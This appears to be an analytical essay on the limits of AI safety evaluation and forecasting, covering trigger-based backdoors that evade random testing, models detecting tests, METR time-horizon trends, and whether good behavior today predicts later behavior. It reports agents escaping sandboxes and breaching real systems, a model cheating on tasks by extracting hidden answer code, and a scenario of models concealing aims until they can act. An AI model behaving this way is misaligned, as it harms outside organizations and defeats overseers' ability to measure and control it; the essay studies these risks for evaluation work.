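| Expected number of triggers | 0.01 | 10,000 |
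| Chance of at least one | about 1% | practically 100% |

The test will probably find no failures in its 10,000 cases. The evaluator could then conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate under test conditions is below about 0.03%. That conclusion is true, but the failure rate in use is more than 30 times that bound. The evaluator would need about three million random test cases for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once.

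Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, states the general result for black-box testing, in which the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs. Let $\varepsilon$ be the trigger's frequency in the test, $\delta$ its frequency in use, and $m$ the number of randomly drawn test cases. Let $L$ be how much worse the model's average loss is when the trigger is present (here 1, because the trigger always causes harm). Compare this model with a safe one that gives the same outputs whenever the trigger is absent. For at least one of the two, any estimate of the average loss in use has an expected error of at least

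$$\frac{\delta L}{4}\,(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

The reasoning resembles the earlier argument about identical inputs and opposite answers. With probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, the test contains no trigger and can't distinguish the two models, whose true losses differ by at least $\delta L$. For at least one of the models, the expected error is therefore at least $\delta L (1-\varepsilon)^m / 2$, which is stronger than the bound above. In the example, the evaluator's safest guess after a clean test is a failure rate of 0.5%, which is half a percentage point too high for the safe model and half a point too low for the other.

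Srivastava notes that the theorem describes the worst case and does not imply that typical models contain such triggers. The theorem also assumes that the evaluator draws test cases at random. Someone who searches for failures, or who knows how use will differ from the tests, may find the trigger much sooner. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that its makers rarely tested in snow. An evaluator who knows that buyers live in a snowy region can add snow to the test. Adding a sign of real use is harder if nobody knows which signs the model responds to, or if the sign is the ability to do real damage.

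The same example shows why a low score on a detection benchmark is only weak reassurance. Suppose 1% of deployed cases are unmistakably real and a model can't distinguish the other 99% from tests. Its AUROC would be 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. If it misbehaved in all of the unmistakable cases and no others, it would still misbehave 10,000 times per million deployed cases.

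### Bounding the difference in behavior

Evaluators can get a stronger result if they can show that the model has almost no information about whether it is being tested or used. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) derives a limit on how much the model's behavior can differ between the two settings, based on how much its internal activity reveals about which one it is in.

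A simple version shows why such a limit exists. Suppose that, on an equal mix of test and real cases, the best possible detector with access to everything the model knows would be right with probability $a$. Then the frequency of any behavior can differ between the two settings by at most

$$2a - 1$$

Suppose the best possible detector can tell tests from real use with accuracy $a$ on an equal mix of the two. The rate of any behavior can then differ between testing and use by at most $2a - 1$, because if it differed by more, one could beat the detector by guessing "real" whenever the behavior occurred and "test" otherwise. If $a$ = 55%, misbehavior can be at most 10 percentage points more common in use than in testing. To limit the difference to 0.1 percentage points, $a$ would have to be at most 50.05%. The bound holds whatever the model's motives, but to use it the evaluator must know how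 accurate the best detector could be.

### More realistic tests

The most direct way to lower $a$ is to make tests more like real use. In its account of safety for long-running models, OpenAI writes that tests should reflect the kinds of work and the length of runs in deployment. After incidents with a new model during internal use, OpenAI paused that use and built tests from the failures it had seen. It reports that improving on these tests led to safer behavior in production, which is the kind of evidence an evaluator needs. But an evaluator who relies on tests built from past failures assumes that future failures will resemble them.

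A test has to seem realistic to the model as well as to evaluators, who may not notice the same flaws. OpenAI warns that newer models may easily recognise an environment that seemed realistic to the previous generation. Replaying old conversations helps less than one might expect. Li and colleagues removed up to nine messages from the end of real conversations and had another model write replacements. The identity of the original model still accounted for 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed. This shows that traces of the earlier model remain, but not that models can recognise a replay.

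### Asking people to spot the test

Another proposal is to have trusted people, using AI tools, try to tell tests from deployments. They work in some environments that imitate the test and others that give them real permissions, and must decide which is which. This avoids giving dangerous permissions to an untrusted model. The team can also train a classifier on the labelled transcripts to find patterns that people miss. If neither the people nor the classifier does better than chance, a model no more capable than they are probably can't tell them apart either.

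This assumes that people explore an environment at least as well as the model would, and that the two environments they see differ in the same way as the actual test and deployment. Neither assumption is safe for a model that is well above expert level, and even current models are better than people at inferring where a text came from.

The results would also be imprecise. If the team judges 200 environments and gets 104 right, its accuracy is 52%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 59%. Even if no detector could do better than the team, misbehavior could be 18 percentage points more common in use than in tests if the true accuracy were 59%. Lowering that limit to one point would take about 38,000 judgments, assuming the team does no better than chance. Human red-teaming (having people look for weaknesses) is therefore better at exposing unrealistic tests than at showing that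 a rare failure will stay rare.

### Looking inside the model

Evaluators can also look for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity, since these may be present even if the model writes nothing about a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models with publicly available weights. For each model, they used 16 pairs of prompts to build a *probe*, a formula that scores internal activity. One prompt in each pair said that the model was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an evaluator.

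At the best layer of each model, the probe separated real conversations from questions in an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the test questions showed no sign that the model recognised the test, and the probe's scores hardly predicted which answers showed such signs. The correlation was below 0.19, and for most models it was no stronger than for a random direction in the model's internal activity.

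Models may recognize tests without saying so, or the probe may be responding to something else that distinguishes the two sets of prompts, such as more formal wording. Heidari and colleagues also pushed the models' internal activity toward the evaluation side, and the models generally wrote more about being in a test. This supports the first explanation, but it doesn't show that the probe detects every form of recognition that affects behavior.

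A developer might instead train a model so that its internal activity reveals less about its setting. Santos-Grueiro tried this on models with deliberate flaws, such as writing insecure code when a trigger appears. The training reduced the failures without measurably harming the models' usefulness. But in some cases, probes could still detect the setting after the failures stopped, and in others, the failures returned as the training pressure increased. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the method makes such behavior harder to learn but can't guarantee its absence.

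All these methods assume that an internal signal means the same thing in a dangerous deployment as it did in the laboratory. The evaluator can't check this assumption for a new model before release, so the safe-to-dangerous shift affects these methods too. Access to internals still lets outsiders check more of a developer's assumptions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give four independent evaluators, including Apollo Research, access to resources such as unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will assess whether the models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

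### Do users get the system that evaluators tested?

A model with fixed weights is like the bismuth in Norton's example, but test results for a model that keeps learning after release can go out of date.

Oxford Martin AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Users sometimes object when it refuses a request, many for legitimate reasons, and the assistant may gradually learn to refuse less often even if nobody attacks it. The refusal rate that evaluators measured before release would then no longer describe the assistant in use. Looking up documents or earlier chats is different because it changes the model's inputs, not its weights.

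In January 2026, Oxford Martin AIGI wrote that this kind of learning had not yet reached leading models at scale. Testing a learning model repeatedly would help, but the model might learn from the tests and get better at passing them without becoming safer.

One proposed safeguard is to limit how far a model may drift before someone must test it again. An evaluator can measure part of this drift without grading any answers, by running the tested and current versions on the same deployed inputs and counting how often their answers differ. If they differ on 3% of cases, the current version's accuracy can be at most three percentage points lower. That limit would be enough for the hospital that expected 74% accuracy and needed 70%, but not for a failure that must stay below one in 100,000, because a 3% difference could include 3,000 new failures in every 100,000 cases.

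### Is the test environment closed?

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured test environments had allowed Claude models to breach three real organizations during some of its cybersecurity evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. Evaluators often assume that nothing a model does in a test can affect the outside world, but that assumption was false in these evaluations.

Such a failure affects the test result as well as the victims. A model with unintended internet access may find answers it was meant to work out, so its score no longer measures the intended skill. The model may also mistake real systems for part of the exercise. Li and colleagues note that models may behave badly because they believe that actions in a simulation have no consequences. If that explains a breach, the breach is poor evidence of how the model would treat systems it knew to be real, but it does show that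 the evaluator can't rely on the model to distinguish real systems from simulated ones.

OpenAI had similar failures. During a test in July 2026, its agents escaped from a sandbox (an environment meant to be closed) and then breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In September, a model in training reached the live internet through a network misconfiguration. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

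OpenAI also ran its new safeguards on a replay of the recorded July activity. The safeguards raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence than the September alert because OpenAI already knew by then what had happened in July.

Engineers can check that a test environment is closed more easily than they can check most assumptions about a model's behavior. Before the test, they can inspect the network settings and try to reach outside systems themselves. They can still miss an opening that a capable model finds, so the check is stronger evidence when monitoring continues during the test and someone is ready to stop it.

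## Extrapolating METR's time horizons

Forecasters can't inspect next year's models, so they often rely on a chart from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It plots each leading model's *time horizon* against its release date. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. On a logarithmic scale, the horizons rise along a fairly straight line. Extending the line gives a date by which AI should be able to do a week's or a month's work.

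"The trend continues" sounds like the uniformity premise, but the forecast needs several specific assumptions, and METR has tested some of them.

### How METR computes a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the shortest, at three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. An eight-hour task is to speed up a trading simulation tool thirtyfold.

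1. Skilled people attempt the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or a researcher's estimate if there are none.
2. Each model attempts each task about eight times, and a program scores the attempts as successes or failures.
3. For each model, the researchers fit a logistic curve of success against task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.
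4. They fit a straight line to the logarithms of the leading models' horizons, plotted against release date. Its slope gives the doubling time.

If $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, $t$ is the task's length and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve, then

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours and $\beta = 1$ succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. With the same horizon and $\beta = 0.6$, tasks have to be as short as about 12 minutes for the model to succeed at 80% of them. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

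METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model has an even chance at every two-hour task, and it also doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

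In the original study, horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. They doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

### Which past should continue?

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks and new estimates for 14 models. The doubling time depended heavily on where the data started. The table extends each trend from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which had a horizon of 320 minutes:

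| Models released since | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years | One month of work (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours | 70 hours | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours | 255 hours | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours | about 1,600 hours | February 2027 |

All three rows assume that the trend continues. Choosing between them requires a view about what has driven progress and since when. A long window includes years when developers built models differently, but a short one contains few models. Kwa and colleagues had only seven leading models when they first calculated a rate for 2024–2025, and they had little confidence in the result.

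The starting point is also uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, so even with a fixed doubling time of 130.8 days, the projected time horizon after one year ranges from 20 to 84 hours.

The choice of tasks also affects the slope of the trend. Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the trend than in any single horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon together. But when METR changed the tasks, its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, even though the two calculations used mostly the same models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

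In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had made every curve too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. If Opus 4.5 lost the full 20%, the one-year forecasts would fall to about 15, 30 and 74 hours. The mistake also tended to understate weak models' horizons, so it made progress look slightly faster than it was.

### The trend's record

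The simple trend correctly predicted that progress would continue in its first year, but its rate was too low. A doubling time of 207 days implies growth by a factor of 2.5 over nine months, and the 143 days that Kwa and colleagues calculated from 2024 models implies a factor of 3.8. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) put the actual growth in the nine months after the paper at about sixfold.

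Later results are less informative. Claude Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Opus 4.5, and the three trends predicted a time horizon of roughly 7 to 9 hours for that date. METR estimated 12 hours, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours. All three predictions fall inside that interval, so the result can't show which window was best.

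The best argument for extending the trend line is that it tolerates large errors in the measured horizons. If every measured horizon is ten times too long, the slope is unchanged and models reach each forecast horizon 3.3 doublings late, or about 14 months at a doubling time of 130.8 days. METR has also found exponential growth in other domains, though with very different horizons. Extending the trend resembles the cases that Lange used against Norton, in which scientists reasonably projected a pattern they couldn't yet explain. The trend is decent evidence that horizons will keep rising, but much weaker evidence for the date they will reach a given length.

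This defense works only if the errors stay the same size. An error that grows as models improve changes the slope, and most of the serious objections to the trend concern errors of this kind.

### Do the tasks represent real work?

METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program can check the results. Real projects often have vague goals, and people working on them have to coordinate with others and avoid serious mistakes. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark therefore provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many knowledge workers.

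Kwa and colleagues ran three checks. They first applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software. Horizons again grew exponentially, but doubled about every 70 days. Part of this speed may be an artifact, because annotators seem to have underestimated the lengths of the easiest tasks.

METR then rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the task was novel or the environment kept changing. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on more and less messy tasks. This supports the assumption that the gap stays constant. But even the messiest tasks had automatic scoring, so the comparison can't show how models progress on work that no program can check.

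The third check used a small set of METR's own pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The models succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of a newcomer's work than to two hours of an experienced employee's.

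Automatic scoring also misses faults that a colleague would notice. METR reports that success drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), maintainers rejected half of the pull requests that had passed SWE-bench's tests, for poor code quality and broken conventions.

Rejections like these can greatly shorten a horizon. Suppose reviewers reject three-eighths of passing work at every task length. A model then needs an 80% pass rate for reviewers to accept half of its attempts, so its 50% horizon under human review equals its 80% horizon under automatic scoring. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon would drop from 12 hours to a little over one. If reviewers reject half of passing work at every length, the model has no 50% horizon.

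The November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The same forecast may therefore be accurate for writing software that passes its tests but wrong for choosing research directions.

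In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI to estimate the 80% horizon on this work. His estimates are about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. The horizons on METR's scale, which he estimates from a general index of AI capability, are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

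Familiarity with the code may explain much of this gap. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If the companies' task lengths reflect experienced staff, adjusting for this difference would reduce OpenAI's factor of 33 to between about 2 and 7. The adjustment is rough because METR's ratio comes from very few tasks.

Naam's other claim is more damaging to the trend. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's line predicts, so the gap is widening. But staff choose which tasks to give the AI. If they give a better model harder tasks of the same length, its success rate may hardly change. Four months of data from one company can't settle whether the gap is widening, but they do mean that anyone who assumes a constant gap has to justify that assumption.

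### Are the human times accurate?

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects measuring a problem's difficulty by how long people take to solve it. The data list one payment-processing task at 23 hours 37 minutes, for example, but that figure doesn't explain what makes the task hard for a model. Human time is still somewhat useful as a measure, since Kwa and colleagues found that its logarithm accounts for about 80% of the variation in models' average success rates. METR itself calls human time a very imperfect proxy for difficulty.

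The task times are also rough, especially for long tasks. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. METR's analysis suggests that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest tasks are probably shorter than listed. Because long tasks are rarer, a task listed at 20 hours is more likely to be an overestimated ten-hour task than an underestimated 40-hour one.

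METR tried to correct for this by adding artificial noise to the times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, while models before Opus 4.5 were hardly affected. If this correction is right, noisy times make recent progress look faster than it was. METR warns against relying on the exact figure, because the method is itself an extrapolation and the true reduction could be between zero and 60%.

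Leaving out failures creates a bias in the other direction. People succeeded in 286 of the original study's 558 attempts at the longer tasks, and only the successes count toward a task's length. If slower workers tend to give up, the listed times are too short. METR hasn't yet adjusted for this.

### Does the curve hold beyond the longest tasks?

None of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 takes more than 30 hours, and METR regards horizons above 16 hours as unreliable. All three one-year forecasts from Opus 4.5 are above 16 hours, so no one could have checked them with the tests that produced the trend.

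Near the limit, the result depends on details that should hardly matter. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, and the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the assumed performance was better than the actual one. The model's failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve stays above 50% for longer. When METR left out the tasks it had published, the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because this removed five long machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done very well. Anthropic said it had not trained on them.

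Time horizons could also follow a logistic trend, which looks exponential at first but levels off at a ceiling. METR considers this a poor fit because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, but the slowdown would be small at first. At a tenth of the ceiling, growth is still at 90% of its original rate, so a doubling time of 131 days would have lengthened only to about 146 days. That is within METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023. Opus 4.5 could therefore be a tenth of the way to a ceiling of 53 hours, and the slowdown would barely be visible in the data. The fit can't exclude such a ceiling, though this doesn't make it likely.

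### Will the inputs keep growing?

Kwa and colleagues expected the trend to speed up as developers trained models to work as agents and used AI to automate AI research. They thought limits on computing power could slow it. There is now evidence on these questions, but its meaning is disputed.

METR spent 11 weeks studying AI research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI itself. If so, even the 88.6-day trend, which ends with Opus 4.5, could be too slow.

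Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. He adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with competitors, which a company can't do indefinitely.

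Companies and governments can also decide to change the inputs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary global slowdown. If developers agreed to one, the trend could end for reasons that past time horizons don't reflect.

### What counts as success?

GPT-5.6 Sol showed how much a horizon can depend on scoring. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

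| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. At 131 days per doubling, this choice makes as much difference as 20 months of progress.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how often the model delivers honest work, but it understates ability if the model could have solved some of those tasks properly. Discarding the attempts assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on similar tasks where it didn't cheat. It also removed all the data for several long tasks, which is a failure of coverage. Counting cheating as success treats finding a bug in the test as equal to doing the work, which seems defensible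 only when studying how well models exploit bugs.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It used other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models. This approach is reasonable for judging the model's risks, but a conclusion based partly on the trend can't also be evidence for the trend.

If later models cheat more, the standard method will increasingly understate what they can do without cheating. A flatter trend line could then reflect either slower progress or more cheating. METR also believes that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat, so a change in wording could change the trend line's slope.

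### Checks that don't require waiting

A forecaster can check several of these assumptions with existing models and tasks. Timing people on the 26 long tasks without human times would be expensive but feasible. If three people spent 15 hours on each task, the total would be 1,170 hours, less than half the 2,529 hours METR recorded for its original study. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors said the team had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars.

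It is more important to test whether the gap between tests and real work is constant. Reviewers could judge work that passed the tests from 2024, 2025 and 2026 models, without knowing which model produced it. If they accepted a similar share from each generation at each task length, accounting for human review would mostly shift the forecast later. If the share fell for newer models, METR's trend line would overstate the growth of useful work. This test partly avoids the extrapolator's circle because it doesn't require access to future models.

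AI companies could also run successive models on one fixed set of internal tasks, as OpenAI did when it compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. This would remove the effect of staff giving harder tasks to better models, which complicates Naam's comparison. When models cheat, evaluators can repair the exploitable tasks and run the models again, then publish the horizon under each way of treating the cheating until the estimates agree.

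A different measure can expose errors that come from reducing performance to human time and a pass or fail. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which people and an AI agent achieve the same improvement for the same money. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model faster, and estimated horizons of $0 to $3,300 for six models. The human side of the comparison is uncertain because it relies on two contributors' recollections and an AI model's estimates.

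Forecasters can't check now what next year's inputs will be or whether the trend will later bend. They can make a forecast testable by registering the window, tasks and scoring rule in advance. The one-year forecasts from Opus 4.5 come due in November 2026, the same month as METR's update, which adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. Those tasks may finally allow a measurement in the range of 19 to 93 hours. But the last change of tasks also changed the trend, so a fair comparison requires measuring Opus 4.5 again on the new tasks.

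## Whether today's systems are evidence about more capable ones

METR's trend concerns how much future models will be able to do. A model could match that trend exactly and still behave differently from less capable models. Current models are helpful most of the time, and none has caused a catastrophe. Some people treat this record as evidence about much more capable models, while others think it is weak evidence without a theory of why models behave as they do.

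### The argument from the record

People who want forecasts to rest on observation distrust the claim that AI is too different from earlier technologies for history to be a guide. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A forecast deserves confidence only to the extent that observed cases support it.
2. People kept control of earlier technologies, and no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe.
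3. Forecasts of catastrophe set these cases aside because superintelligent AI, far more capable than any person, would be different in kind.
4. That claim comes from reasoning about what intelligence makes possible, since nobody has observed a superintelligent system.
5. So forecasts of catastrophe deserve little confidence.

They also object that the claim "AI is different" can never be disproved. If a skeptic says that slow laboratory experiments will hold AI back, a believer can reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way around them. If current models behave well, the believer can say that they aren't capable enough yet. The objection is fair against anyone who gives an imagined system whatever property the argument needs.

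The first premise is also a problem for the skeptics, because nobody has observed a superintelligent system behaving safely either. It supports a forecast of safety no more than a forecast of catastrophe. To infer that there will probably be no catastrophe later because there has been none yet, a skeptic has to add the uniformity premise.

Not everyone who appeals to observation does this. Naam wants forecasters to stop being "AI theorists" and become "AI empiricists," but he mainly means that they should use data from real work instead of benchmarks. He is asking for better evidence about current systems, and someone who expects future systems to be very different can agree with him.

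### A fund that has always paid

Yudkowsky, in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, attacks the step from past to future with a story about an investment fund. (He has long warned that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone.) The fund's spokesperson points out that every investor who withdrew money after two years got back 144% of it, and concludes that future investors will too. Anyone who doubts this, the spokesperson says, is trusting elaborate theories over observation. The reply has six steps:

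1. "Past investors got back 144%" and "the next investors will get back 144%" are different claims.
2. Getting from the first to the second requires a further claim that connects them, and nobody has observed that claim to be true either.
3. So every forecast relies on a theory of what produces the observations, including the forecast that nothing will change.
4. At least two theories explain the payments. The manager may really earn 20% a year, or he may be paying earlier investors with later investors' money.
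5. The payments fit both theories, so choosing between them requires other knowledge about the world.
6. Calling one forecast "empirical" doesn't make it more likely to be true.

The first three steps are close to Hume's argument, and the fourth resembles Goodman's. One character in the dialogue suggests generalizing only within the context in which the observations were made. Yudkowsky replies that deciding what counts as the same context also requires a theory. For example, someone could refuse to apply pre-2025 measurements of the electron's mass to later years on the grounds that the context has changed, and we would reject this because of what we believe about electrons.

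Applied to AI, the argument is that a harmless model would behave well today, but so would a model that hides its aims until it can act on them successfully. Yudkowsky sketches five stages, which he calls oversimplified. Models are at first too weak to consider taking over. In the second stage they talk about it wildly, and in the third they have more coherent aims that training can still remove. They conceal their aims in the fourth stage and act on them in the fifth. Good behavior in the fourth stage would be little evidence of how models would behave in the fifth.

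The logic seems right, but the story makes the danger look better established than it is. Readers distrust the fund because they know that reliable returns of 20% are very hard to earn and that similar funds have collapsed. That knowledge is also a record, though a broader one than the spokesperson wants people to use. Suppose 99 out of 100 funds with such returns are frauds, and that frauds and honest funds alike always pay for the first two years. After two years of payments, the chance of fraud is still 99%. Likewise, if harmless and scheming models would behave equally well, good behavior doesn't change the probability of scheming. But there are no earlier superintelligent systems from which to estimate the starting probability, so good behavior gives neither someone who starts at 1% nor someone who starts at 90% a reason to move.

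Another objection came from a reader of the dialogue who looked for real people who argue like the spokesperson and mostly found people who admit that AI may be dangerous but want to see evidence before acting. This is a position about policy, and it works only if clear evidence arrives before serious harm. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the problem of when to act an "evidence dilemma" because acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting can leave society exposed.

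Another reader defended simple rules such as Laplace's rule of succession. These rules work well when cases are random draws from one source, but a developer's next model isn't a random draw from the same source as the last.

A third reader imagined the mind as a market of forecasters, where the one who always bets on "more of the same" has earned a lot of money and therefore deserves influence. This resembles Schurz's meta-induction. The reader also raised the obvious objection that a fraudster can arrange the observations to make that forecaster rich. Schurz's guarantee still holds in that case, but a good average over many rounds doesn't help much if a single round can be catastrophic.

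### How long a finding lasts

Even if no model is deceptive, the speed at which models change is another reason for caution. AI developers deliberately change their models every few months, and the models do a growing share of that work. By the time researchers understand one model, its developer may have replaced it, and their findings may not hold for the new one. Astronomers, by contrast, could spend centuries working out the orbits of the planets because the orbits barely changed in the meantime.

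How quickly a finding expires depends on what it is about. peralice's finding that announcing a benchmark made little difference to Claude Fable's shortcuts held for one version. Bean and colleagues' finding that people leave out symptoms is partly about people, who change more slowly than chatbots. The proof that ungraded inputs cannot reveal changed answers will not expire.

The relation between models' performance on different kinds of task can also shift. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports a mistaken forecast about software tasks whose results are easy to check. The forecast was that models' 50% time horizon on these tasks would be about four times their horizon on METR's tasks, but it now seems to be about 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100. The same post estimates that horizons on random internal tasks at AI companies are only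 two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that this gap is not growing rapidly. Naam's estimate of this gap was more than ten times as large. He used an 80% success rate and different estimates of task length, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but anyone converting benchmark results into estimates of real work has to choose between very different conversion factors.

An inference from today's models to the next generation is easier to defend than one to models many generations away. Suppose each generation has a 95% chance of resembling its predecessor in some respect that matters for safety. The chance that this holds through ten generations is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If developers tested each generation and waited for the results before building the next, they would only need to infer one generation ahead at a time, provided the tests still worked.

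### Choosing a reference class

A *reference class* is a group of past cases that a forecaster uses as a guide to a new one. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the research group AI Futures Project, disputes six of that paper's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits. The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027.

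Yudkowsky would allow a forecaster to rely on a reference class if there is only one defensible choice of class and the new case is as similar to the cases in the class as they are to one another. The second condition is close to exchangeability. His example is estimating when you will finish your holiday shopping, since this year's shopping is no more unusual than any other year's.

Superintelligent AI fails the first condition because the possible comparisons, which include electricity, earlier AI models, and the arrival of humans among less intelligent animals, suggest different answers. This also counts against anyone who is confident because of the comparison with humans. Narrower questions can come closer to meeting the conditions. For example, there are enough old benchmarks to give a reasonable idea of how long models take to master a new one.

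Forecasters can also ask experts to weigh all the comparisons themselves. This uses more knowledge than any single class, but a commenter on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* looked into two major expert surveys and concluded that the results are extremely sensitive to survey design. And if a panel's median forecast is 2040, a critic can't tell from that date which belief to dispute.

### A forecast built from parts

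The AI Futures Project instead bases its forecasts on a model with three stages, in which AI automates coding, then acquires *research taste* (skill at choosing which experiments to run), and then accelerates its own development. The first milestone, the Automated Coder, is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a simple version of the first stage. Let $u$ be the present coding uplift, or how many times faster engineers work with AI. Let $d$ be the time in which $u-1$ doubles, and $U$ the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives. If the growth is exponential, the wait is

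$$d \,\log_2 \frac{U-1}{u-1}$$

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated that $u$ was 2, $d$ was 5 months and $U$ was 20. That implies a wait of about 21 months, until May 2028. Changing one number at a time shows how much each matters:

| Changed part | New value and its source | Wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present uplift | 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study | 33 months | May 2029 |
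| Present uplift | 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months, from staff surveys after a correction | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift at the milestone | 32, from the full model | 25 months | September 2028 |

The present uplift matters most, but the evidence for it is poor. METR thinks its own figure is too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to join the study. Estimates from staff surveys are probably too high. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that software engineers in a METR study greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. He also cites an estimate of 1.6 for overall labor productivity, where staff had reported 4.

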